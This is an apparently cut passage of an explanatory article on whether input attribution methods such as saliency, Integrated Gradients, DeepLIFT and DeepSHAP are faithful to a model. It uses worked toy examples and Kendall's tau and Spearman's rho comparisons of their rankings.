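# Do plausible input attributions identify what causes a model's prediction? Saliency, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and the meaning of their disagreement

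## What an attribution claims, and how two rankings are compared

Input attribution methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, a method gives each feature of the input (such as a word in a sentence, a pixel in an image, or an entry on a loan application) a number for its contribution to the model's output. Developers use these numbers to look for errors and biases, and other people use them to decide whether to rely on a prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade or so. For the same prediction, different methods often rank the same features differently, and there is no obvious way to tell which ranking, if any, is right.

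Attribution methods can disagree about which words matter even in a six-word film review. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a paper that introduces a software library for comparing attribution methods, tests a publicly available sentiment classifier on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier missed the sarcasm, giving a probability of 0.92 to "positive", 0.06 to "neutral" and 0.01 to "negative". The paper then scores each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) with six methods. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings, gave each "great" 0.35 and "nap" zero. Saliency, which measures how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in a word's numerical representation, ranked "nap" first with 0.23, followed by "movie" and then the second "great".

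*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), represents the model as a function f that maps an input x with d features to a single number. For a classifier, that number is the score of one class. An attribution is a list of d numbers that divides the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. It concerns only one prediction, since the word "great" may decide the prediction for one review and make no difference for the next.

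Assigning credit also requires an alternative input to compare with, called the baseline or reference. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after someone has specified what the input should have been instead. Common baselines are all zeros, the average of the training data, a blurred copy of the image or, for text, a row of padding tokens (the filler symbols that bring short sentences up to a fixed length). Many methods take the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline, and divide it among the input features. The choice of baseline can distort the result. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, warns that an important region can get a low score if its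 values happen to match a constant baseline. Saliency uses no baseline, which is one reason not to read SHAP's 0.35 and saliency's 0.14 for the same word as amounts of the same thing.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat-map, the usual coloured display of attribution scores, as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

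Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing attribution scores with human annotations. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used three datasets in which people had marked the words that support the correct label. Each word is either marked or unmarked, so the annotations don't rank the words. The comparison uses average precision, which is high when the marked words are near the top of a method's ranking.

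The nap review shows how much then depends on the annotator. We rank five of its words, "movie", "for", "a", the second "great" and "nap". An annotator who asks what the reviewer thought of the film would mark "nap". Saliency ranks that word first and gets an average precision of 1, while SHAP ranks it last and gets 1/5. An annotator who starts from the label "positive" and looks for support would mark "great". With that choice, SHAP gets 1 and saliency gets 1/3, although the model and both sets of scores are unchanged. Atanasova and colleagues caution that agreement with annotators does not necessarily mean that the scores explain the prediction.

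Whether a ranking is faithful depends on the model. Suppose two classifiers both label the review positive. One counts occurrences of "great". The other learned from reviews in which only enthusiasts used exclamation marks, and it responds to "!" alone. A ranking with "great" on top is faithful to the word counter but not to the punctuation classifier. It looks equally plausible for both, because a person inspecting it sees the same sentence, label and scores. A ranking can also be faithful but implausible. One with "!" on top is faithful to the punctuation classifier, but most people would take it for a bug. A ranking with "nap" on top is unfaithful to both classifiers, though it appeals to anyone who gets the joke.

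Faithfulness comes in degrees. An attribution summarizes the workings of a large network in a few numbers, so it always loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than classify methods as faithful or unfaithful. The degree is hard to measure because, as Sun's doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxy tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Sun still considers how to validate these tests an open problem.

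### Causal importance

Anyone who can run the model can at least measure what happens to the output when the input changes. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or to an internal value of the model, made in order to measure its effect on the output. The causal importance of a feature is how much the output changes when an experimenter changes that feature and holds everything else fixed. For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, write this as a difference of two probabilities, both supplied by the model:

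effect of feature i = P(y | feature i = 1, the rest as it is) − P(y | feature i = 0, the rest as it is)

For "nap", this means running the classifier on the review with the word and without it, and subtracting.

Changing a feature is different from observing its value. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, whose two inputs are always equal in the observed data. Because x₂ is perfectly correlated with the output, observing it is enough to predict the output exactly. But x₂ has no causal importance, since changing it while holding x₁ fixed leaves the output the same.

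The definition leaves the experimenter to decide how to change a feature and which features to change together. The experimenter can delete "nap", replace it with a mask symbol or replace it with "evening", and the classifier may respond differently to each version. The choice of features matters too. If a classifier outputs "positive" whenever "great" occurs at least once, deleting either "great" from the nap review changes nothing, so each has a causal importance of zero by this test, but deleting both flips the label. A figure for causal importance therefore means little unless we know which features the experimenter changed and what replaced them.

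An input can have causal importance for a model without causing the outcome in the world. Cheng and colleagues use the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise and fall together. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone enters a higher sales figure, so sales have causal importance for the model, although selling less ice cream would not prevent drownings. Cheng and colleagues call this effect "inherently association", while Janzing and colleagues call a model's inputs causes of its output, but both describe what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same. The term "causal importance" follows the usage of Janzing and colleagues, who refer only to the technical system that turns inputs into outputs.

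Cheng and colleagues prove that the two kinds of cause coincide under strict conditions. The data must reflect the real causal structure, and the model must reproduce the data's conditional probabilities exactly. There must be no unobserved variables, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. Under these conditions, a feature has a non-zero average effect on the model's prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome in the world. With unobserved variables the link weakens, and features that are not causes of the outcome can also have a non-zero average effect on the prediction.

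Which kind of cause matters depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) considers loan applicants who want to lower the risk of default that a bank's model predicts for them. They need to know what the model responds to, which is the same as asking what causes its prediction. Changing features in the order given by attributions based on interventions lowered the predicted risk much more than using the order given by attributions based on observed correlations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead builds the causal relations between real-world features into the scores, which suits someone who wants to learn about the world through the model.

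### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Different attribution methods produce scores on different scales, so researchers usually compare the rankings instead of the scores. A rank correlation measures the similarity of two rankings as a number between −1 and 1. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), for example, defines the agreement between two methods as Kendall's tau over the scores of all tokens in the input.

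Kendall's tau works through every possible pair of words. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same word of the two higher, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n words,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the denominator is the number of pairs. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

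Spearman's rho starts from how far each word moves between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because d is squared, one word that moves a long way counts more than several words that each move one place. Both formulas assume that no two words tie. SHAP's published scores for the nap review contain ties (0.35 for both occurrences of "great", 0.05 for both "for" and "!"), so the calculation below leaves out the first "Great" and the exclamation mark. The remaining scores come from Attanasio and colleagues.

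| Word | SHAP score | SHAP rank | Saliency score | Saliency rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | 0.12 | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| for | 0.05 | 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.06 | 3 | 0.04 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| great | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| nap | −0.00 | 5 | 0.23 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Five words make ten pairs. Four are concordant, because both methods rank "movie" and "great" above "for" and "a". The other six are discordant. Four of those involve "nap", which SHAP ranks last and saliency ranks first. The remaining two are "movie" with "great" and "for" with "a". So τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The squared rank differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 24)/(5 × 24) = −0.2 as well.

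The two coefficients match only by coincidence in this example. If SHAP had scored "for" at 0.06 and "a" at 0.05 instead of the other way round, tau would be 0 and rho would be −0.1. A difference of 0.01 between two unimportant words would have moved tau from mild disagreement to no net agreement or disagreement, because tau gives the pair "for" and "a" the same weight as the pair "great" and "nap".

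Neither coefficient measures the size of the scores. A method that gave "great" 0.96 and the other four words very small scores in SHAP's order would have a tau and a rho of 1 with SHAP, although SHAP gives "movie" about a third as much as "great".

Signs make rankings harder to compare. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the sentence, gave "nap" 0.17, "for" 0.03, "a" −0.01, "movie" −0.08 and "great" −0.24. Ranked from highest to lowest, the words are in exactly the reverse of SHAP's order, and tau is −1. Ranked by absolute value, which treats strong evidence against "positive" as important, "great" comes first for both methods and tau is +0.2. Any rank correlation between signed attributions depends on this choice. It also compares only the order of the features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* cites a distinction between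 order and two other things on which methods can differ, namely which features are critical and whether each one counts for or against the prediction.

The meaning of a tau value also depends on whether the second list is another method's attribution, as in the table, or a list of measured effects. Attanasio and colleagues deleted each token of the nap review in turn, recorded the change in the prediction, and computed tau between these leave-one-out effects and each method's scores for all seven tokens. SHAP reached 0.43, saliency 0.05 and LIME −0.33. The highest value, 0.52, went to a variant of Integrated Gradients (a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input), even though it had scored all seven tokens as evidence against the label "positive". Attanasio and colleagues still judged SHAP the most faithful of the six, based on two further tests that remove or keep several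 top-ranked tokens at once.

### Four views of what would settle the matter

People who use or study attribution methods give four different grounds for believing a ranking. One view is that a ranking deserves belief when it picks out the features a knowledgeable person would have picked. Another is that faithful methods should converge, so a ranking gains support when other established methods produce a similar one. A more permissive view is that each method measures something different, depending on its baseline and its rules for sharing out credit, so SHAP and saliency can both be correct about the nap review while disagreeing about "nap". The most demanding view is that a ranking shows what causes a prediction only if it predicts how the output will change when someone intervenes on the input.

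## How saliency, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP score the same input

Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of what each method computes. The methods differ mainly in how they treat models that are not linear, and a function of three inputs is enough to show the differences:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.3x₃

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and many neural networks apply it in most of their units. Let each input be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, with x₁ and x₂ for two occurrences of "great" and x₃ for "movie". One "great" raises the score f by 1, a second adds nothing, and "movie" adds 0.3. The score is 1.3 with all three words present and 0 with none. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the part with x₁ and x₂ to illustrate saturation, a state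 in which an input has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer matter.

### Saliency and input times gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an image classifier in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to a given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Saliency is the size of these derivatives at the actual input x:

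saliencyᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

To compute saliency, software runs the network on the input and then applies backpropagation, the procedure that supplies derivatives during training. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all features. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. Language models represent each word as a long vector (its embedding), so a word usually has several hundred derivatives. The software has to combine these into one score, for instance by taking the length of the vector they form.

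At the input (1, 1, 1), the number inside relu is −1. Because relu is flat there, small changes to x₁ or x₂ don't affect the output, and saliency gives (0, 0, 0.3). The zeros are correct for small changes, but a user can't tell from them what would happen if "great" were removed from the review.

The absolute value also hides whether a feature speaks for or against the prediction. Input times gradient keeps the sign, at the same cost of one backward pass:

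scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when an input goes to zero, which makes zero the method's hidden baseline. The estimate assumes that the slope at the input stays the same down to zero, which is false for saturated inputs, so the three words again get (0, 0, 0.3). The product can also be far too large. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a unit computes relu(x − 10). Input times gradient gives 0 at x = 9.9 but 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output has only risen to 0.1.

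### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients gets around flat regions by collecting slopes on the whole way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the software picks evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

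With a baseline of zero, the line in the three-word example consists of the points (α, α, α). The slope for x₁ and x₂ is 1 until α reaches one half, where relu becomes flat, and 0 after that, for an average of 0.5. The slope for x₃ is 0.3 throughout, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

These scores add up to 1.3, which is f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. It also lets users check the arithmetic, since the calculation needs more points if the scores do not add up to this difference.

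Sundararajan and colleagues judge attribution methods by several axioms, including completeness. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradients fail this test. For 1 − relu(1 − x) with input 2 and baseline 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values.

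Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these, but that does not make it the only reasonable method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that it is unique. They prove four replacement theorems, each showing that a different set of axioms singles out Integrated Gradients within a certain class of methods. Someone who rejects one of the axioms, or allows a wider class, has no reason to accept its scores as the one correct attribution.

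### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. It first runs the network on both and records every unit's value each time. The difference between a unit's two values is its Δ. DeepLIFT then passes contributions backwards from the output, requiring the contributions of a unit's inputs to add up to that unit's Δ.

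The bookkeeping uses multipliers. The multiplier from x to y is the contribution of x to y, divided by Δx. It is a slope like a derivative, but over the whole step from baseline to input. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule, where the sum runs over all units yⱼ between x and the output z:

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z)

A feature's final score is its multiplier to the output times its Δ. Two rules give the multipliers for single steps. If y is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's multiplier is its weight. If y is a nonlinear function of one input x, such as relu, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx, or to the ordinary derivative when Δx is close to zero.

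In the three-word example, the number inside relu falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so its Δ is −2. Relu's output falls from 1 to 0, a Δ of −1. Relu's multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5, although its derivative at the input is zero. The weights before and after relu are both −1, so x₁'s total multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), the same as for Integrated Gradients.

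The two methods do not always match. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the line. Rescale averages the slope of each unit separately and then multiplies the averages, and a product of averages is generally not the average of the products. As a result, Rescale scores can depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

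relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂)) and relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

With an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, the input to the outer ReLU in the left network goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 0.5 and the DeepLIFT scores are (1.5, −0.5). In the right network, the input to the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training might produce either version by chance, and that an explanation of the model should not depend on which one it produces.

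Rescale also has trouble with inputs that push in opposite directions. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − relu(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Rescale gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, and none to x₂, although the output would be 0 if either were missing. The RevealCancel rule deals with this by splitting the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. For a unit y = g(x) with baseline value x⁰, the positive part gets

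Δy⁺ = ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰)] + ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

which is the average effect of adding it before and after the negative part. The negative part gets the same expression with the signs swapped. Each part then has its own multiplier, and in the example both inputs score 0.5. In the three-word example the two rules agree, because "great" only ever pushes one way.

Whether RevealCancel works better than Rescale depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues got better results with RevealCancel when explaining a classifier of handwritten digits. On simulated DNA sequences, they got cleaner scores by applying Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected one. They argue that units which stay below their threshold may be responding to noise, and that RevealCancel can assign credit to that noise. So two studies that report DeepLIFT scores may have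 used different rules.

The scores may also be for different outputs, such as a probability or the sum it is computed from. Suppose a model adds x₁ and x₂ and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid, a function that levels off at 0 and 1. If the baseline is x₁ = x₂ = 0, the baseline probability is 0.5. When x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of about 0.5. When both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but the two inputs split the increase equally, so x₁ gets only about 0.25 even though its value has doubled. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the sum before the sigmoid.

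### Exact Shapley values

The Shapley value is the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's share is the average amount by which the profit rises when that employee joins the others. For a model, the features are the employees. With a single baseline, v(S) is the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With d features in the set N, feature i gets

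φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The formula can therefore also be calculated by hand by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when i is added. In the three-word example, whichever "great" is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each "great" comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5, while "movie" always adds 0.3 and gets 0.3.

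For a given v, four axioms determine the Shapley value: completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove a related result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Their result covers all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, and it replaces the last three axioms with missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

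Integrated Gradients shares most of these properties but can still give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it assigns (1, 0), while the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from 0, and x₁ gets all the credit because it stays the smaller of the two. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs on one at a time, and they share the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both are on. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one of these results "somewhat subjective".

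Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features, or 2ᵈ runs of the model for d features. That is about a million runs for 20 features, and it is infeasible for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The values can instead be estimated by sampling random orders of the features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression, and fits that regression on a sample of subsets. Both methods need only the model's outputs, but their scores vary from one sample to the next unless the samples are large.

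### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

DeepSHAP uses the structure of a neural network to avoid sampling subsets. Shapley values are easy to calculate for small components, such as one weighted sum or one relu. Lundberg and Lee calculate the values for these components, turn them into DeepLIFT multipliers and pass them backwards through the network with DeepLIFT's chain rule. For a function with a single input, the Shapley value is the whole change Δy by completeness, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx, as in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

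The original version used one baseline, the average of the inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, showed that this is wrong for nonlinear models. Their revised version calculates scores against each baseline in a set D separately and averages the scores:

DeepSHAPᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ over x′ in D of DeepLIFTᵢ(x, x′)

Averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from scoring against the average baseline, even for a single relu. For an input of 2 and baselines of −1 and 1, the output rises by 2 from the first baseline and by 1 from the second, so the average score is 1.5. The average baseline is 0, which gives a score of 2. DeepSHAP's scores sum to the output on the input minus the average output on the baselines. DeepSHAP needs one DeepLIFT calculation per baseline, and the 2019 experiments used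 up to 1,000 baselines.

The same averaging works for other methods. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applies it to Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and Shapley values alike. GradientSHAP is the version for Integrated Gradients. It belongs to the SHAP family by name, but it does not appear in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. The construction comes from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, who call it expected gradients:

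scoreᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

For each draw, GradientSHAP picks a random baseline x′ from the data and a random point on the line from it to the input, then computes one gradient at that point. This avoids computing a full integral for every baseline. With only one baseline, GradientSHAP is a randomized estimate of Integrated Gradients, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out.

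With few draws, the randomness can change a ranking. In the three-word example with a zero baseline, a draw gives each "great" a score of 1 if α is below one half and 0 otherwise. The chance that α is below one half in at most one of five draws is 6 in 32, or about 19 percent. In that case, each "great" averages 0.2 or less and ranks behind "movie", which scores 0.3.

### Leave-one-out, LIME and a comparison

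Leave-one-out deletes one feature at a time, or sets it to its baseline value, and scores the feature by how much the output drops.

LIME makes altered copies of the input by removing random features, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

The table compares the nine methods. "Complete" means that a method's scores always sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, or minus its average output across the baselines if there are several.

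| Method | Signed | Baseline | Complete | Cost for d features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | usually not | none | no | one backward pass |
| Input times gradient | yes | zero, implicitly | no | one backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | yes | replacement for the removed feature | no | d + 1 model runs |
| LIME | yes | replacement for removed features | no | one model run per altered copy |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | one | yes, up to rounding | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
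| DeepLIFT | yes | one | yes | two forward passes, one backward |
| Exact Shapley | yes | one or several | yes | 2ᵈ model runs per baseline |
| DeepSHAP | yes | usually several | yes | one DeepLIFT calculation per baseline |
| GradientSHAP | yes | usually several | on average over draws | one gradient per draw |

### Why the baseline methods agree on a linear model

When methods with an explicit baseline use the same baseline x′, all the differences between their scores come from nonlinearity in the model. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The gradient is wᵢ everywhere, so the integral in Integrated Gradients is wᵢ and the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). DeepLIFT's multiplier for a weighted sum is the weight, so its score is the same. For the Shapley value, switching feature i from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) whichever features are already present, so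 the average change is also wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). Leave-one-out switches the feature back to its baseline value and scores the decrease in output, which is again wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′).

Input times gradient gives wᵢxᵢ, so it matches the other methods only if the baseline is zero. For that case, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that it coincides with DeepLIFT and leave-one-out. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP average wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) over the baselines, which for a linear model gives the same scores as using the average baseline once.

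Saliency can differ even here, because it ignores the feature's value. With weights 2 and 1, the input (1, 5) and a zero baseline, saliency gives (2, 1) and ranks x₁ first. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP give (2, 5) and rank x₂ first.

So if Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT disagree when they use the same baseline and the integral is accurate, the network is nonlinear somewhere between the baseline and the input. Such disagreement is common in language models. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured a mean Kendall's tau of only 0.14 between the two methods on a transformer that classified film reviews, with padding tokens as the baseline.

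### Opposite rankings of the same three words

For the three-word function, saliency, input times gradient and leave-one-out all give (0, 0, 0.3) and rank "movie" first. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and rank "movie" last. Because the two occurrences of "great" tie in both rankings, the comparison needs tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. If T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie in each ranking,

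τ_b = (C − D) / √[(n(n − 1)/2 − T₁)(n(n − 1)/2 − T₂)]

The three words form three pairs. One pair is tied in both rankings and the other two are discordant, so τ_b = −2/√(2 × 2) = −1, which is the greatest possible disagreement.

The saliency and DeepLIFT scores each match a different experiment. Removing either "great" alone leaves the output at 1.3, while removing "movie" lowers it by 0.3. These single removals reproduce the saliency scores exactly. But removing both occurrences of "great" lowers the output by 1.0, which is the sum of their DeepLIFT scores and more than three times the effect of "movie". Adding a single word to an empty review also matches DeepLIFT's order, since either "great" raises the output by 1 and "movie" raises it by 0.3.

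Shrikumar and colleagues treat the zeros as a failure of gradients and single removals, because they hide inputs that the model plainly uses. That is a fair complaint if the goal is to learn which inputs the prediction is based on, but the zero is more useful to an editor who is thinking of cutting one "great". Changing one "great" has an effect of 1 if the other is absent and 0 if it is present. The score of 0.5 is the average of these two effects and is not the effect in either case.

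The measured disagreement also depends on how much "movie" adds, which has nothing to do with saturation. If "movie" added 0.6 instead of 0.3, the baseline methods would give (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) and rank it first, as saliency does. Tau-b would rise from −1 to 1, although the methods' scores for "great" would still differ by the same amount.

### Why DeepSHAP is not an exact Shapley value

DeepLIFT and the Shapley value agree on the three-word function because they have little choice. The two occurrences of "great" are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness force them to share the total equally. The agreement ends when two inputs push in opposite directions. Consider

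g(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (2, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output rises from 0 to 1. Under Rescale, the number inside relu also rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the scores are 1 × 2 = 2 and −1 × 1 = −1.

The Shapley value averages each input's effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 2, and x₂ then lowers it to 1. If x₂ is added first, the output stays at 0, because relu(−1) is 0, and x₁ then raises it to 1. The average is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 for x₂. RevealCancel makes the same calculation with Δx⁺ = 2 and Δx⁻ = −1, so it also gives (1.5, −0.5).

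Rescale goes wrong because relu is linear between the baseline and the full input. Rescale therefore treats the whole function as linear and misses the case where x₂ is present without x₁. Integrated Gradients follows the same straight path and also gives (2, −1), as does GradientSHAP with this single baseline, however many samples it draws.

DeepSHAP with one baseline is the same as DeepLIFT, so DeepSHAP built on Rescale also returns (2, −1). Sarpong and Commey state in their survey that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, but g is such a network and DeepSHAP is not exact for it. The pair of equivalent networks from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also shows that the claim is false. Both networks consist only of linear and ReLU layers, and they have the same Shapley values, (1.5, −0.5), because Shapley values depend only on a function's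 outputs. Rescale gives those values for one network but (2, −1) for the other.

The papers that developed DeepSHAP do not claim that it is exact for such networks. Lundberg and Lee write its last step with an approximation sign, and say that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values assuming the features are independent and the model is linear. Chen and colleagues (2019) call passing nonlinear attributions back linearly "clearly an approximation". In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) prove exactness only for models whose components are all linear.

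The error can change how inputs are ranked. If g has a third input, so that it computes relu(x₁ − x₂) + 1.7x₃, and x₃ is 1, Rescale gives (2, −1, 1.7) and ranks x₁ first. The exact Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5, 1.7), which rank x₃ first. Using more baselines corrects the mistake of comparing with one average input, but each comparison still contains the Rescale rule's error, and these errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

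RevealCancel reduces the error without removing it. It calculates a Shapley value for two players, all the positive changes together and all the negative changes together, and then divides each group's value among its inputs in proportion to their changes. With three inputs, the result no longer matches the Shapley values exactly. For relu(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at (3, 1, 2) with a zero baseline, Rescale gives (3, 1, −2), RevealCancel gives (2.25, 0.75, −1), and the Shapley values are about (2.33, 0.83, −1.17). Chen and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that the inputs can be split into more groups, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

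The 2019 paper compares these rules' scores with exact Shapley values for relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), again with a baseline of zero. This small test used 100 sampled inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the Shapley values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel.

DeepSHAP trades exactness for speed. In the 2021 experiments, it was at least ten times faster than methods that treat the model as a black box. Chen and colleagues recommend it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate further, particularly with large models or many features. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with axiomatic guarantees to completion, or using a model that people can interpret directly.

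## The view that a plausible attribution shows what the model uses

Most people who use an attribution method see only the heat-map, and they judge it by whether the highlighted features make sense. There is a reasonable argument for doing so. Suppose a classifier correctly tells horses from cars in thousands of photographs it wasn't trained on. The animal or vehicle is usually the only thing in a picture that reliably indicates the class, so the model probably responds to it, and a faithful map should mark it. If a method's maps do mark the horses, that is some evidence that the method is faithful, because the maps could have marked something else.

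The argument also covers maps that surprise people. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues explained a horse-or-car classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. People wouldn't mark the watermark as part of a horse, but they can easily see how a model might exploit it. Many researchers took the case as proof that attribution maps can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons.

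The weak step is inferring from a model's accuracy which features it uses. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the intended features. An annotation of the horse also stays the same whichever model is examined, so a comparison with it can't show a difference between two models.

### How researchers measure plausibility

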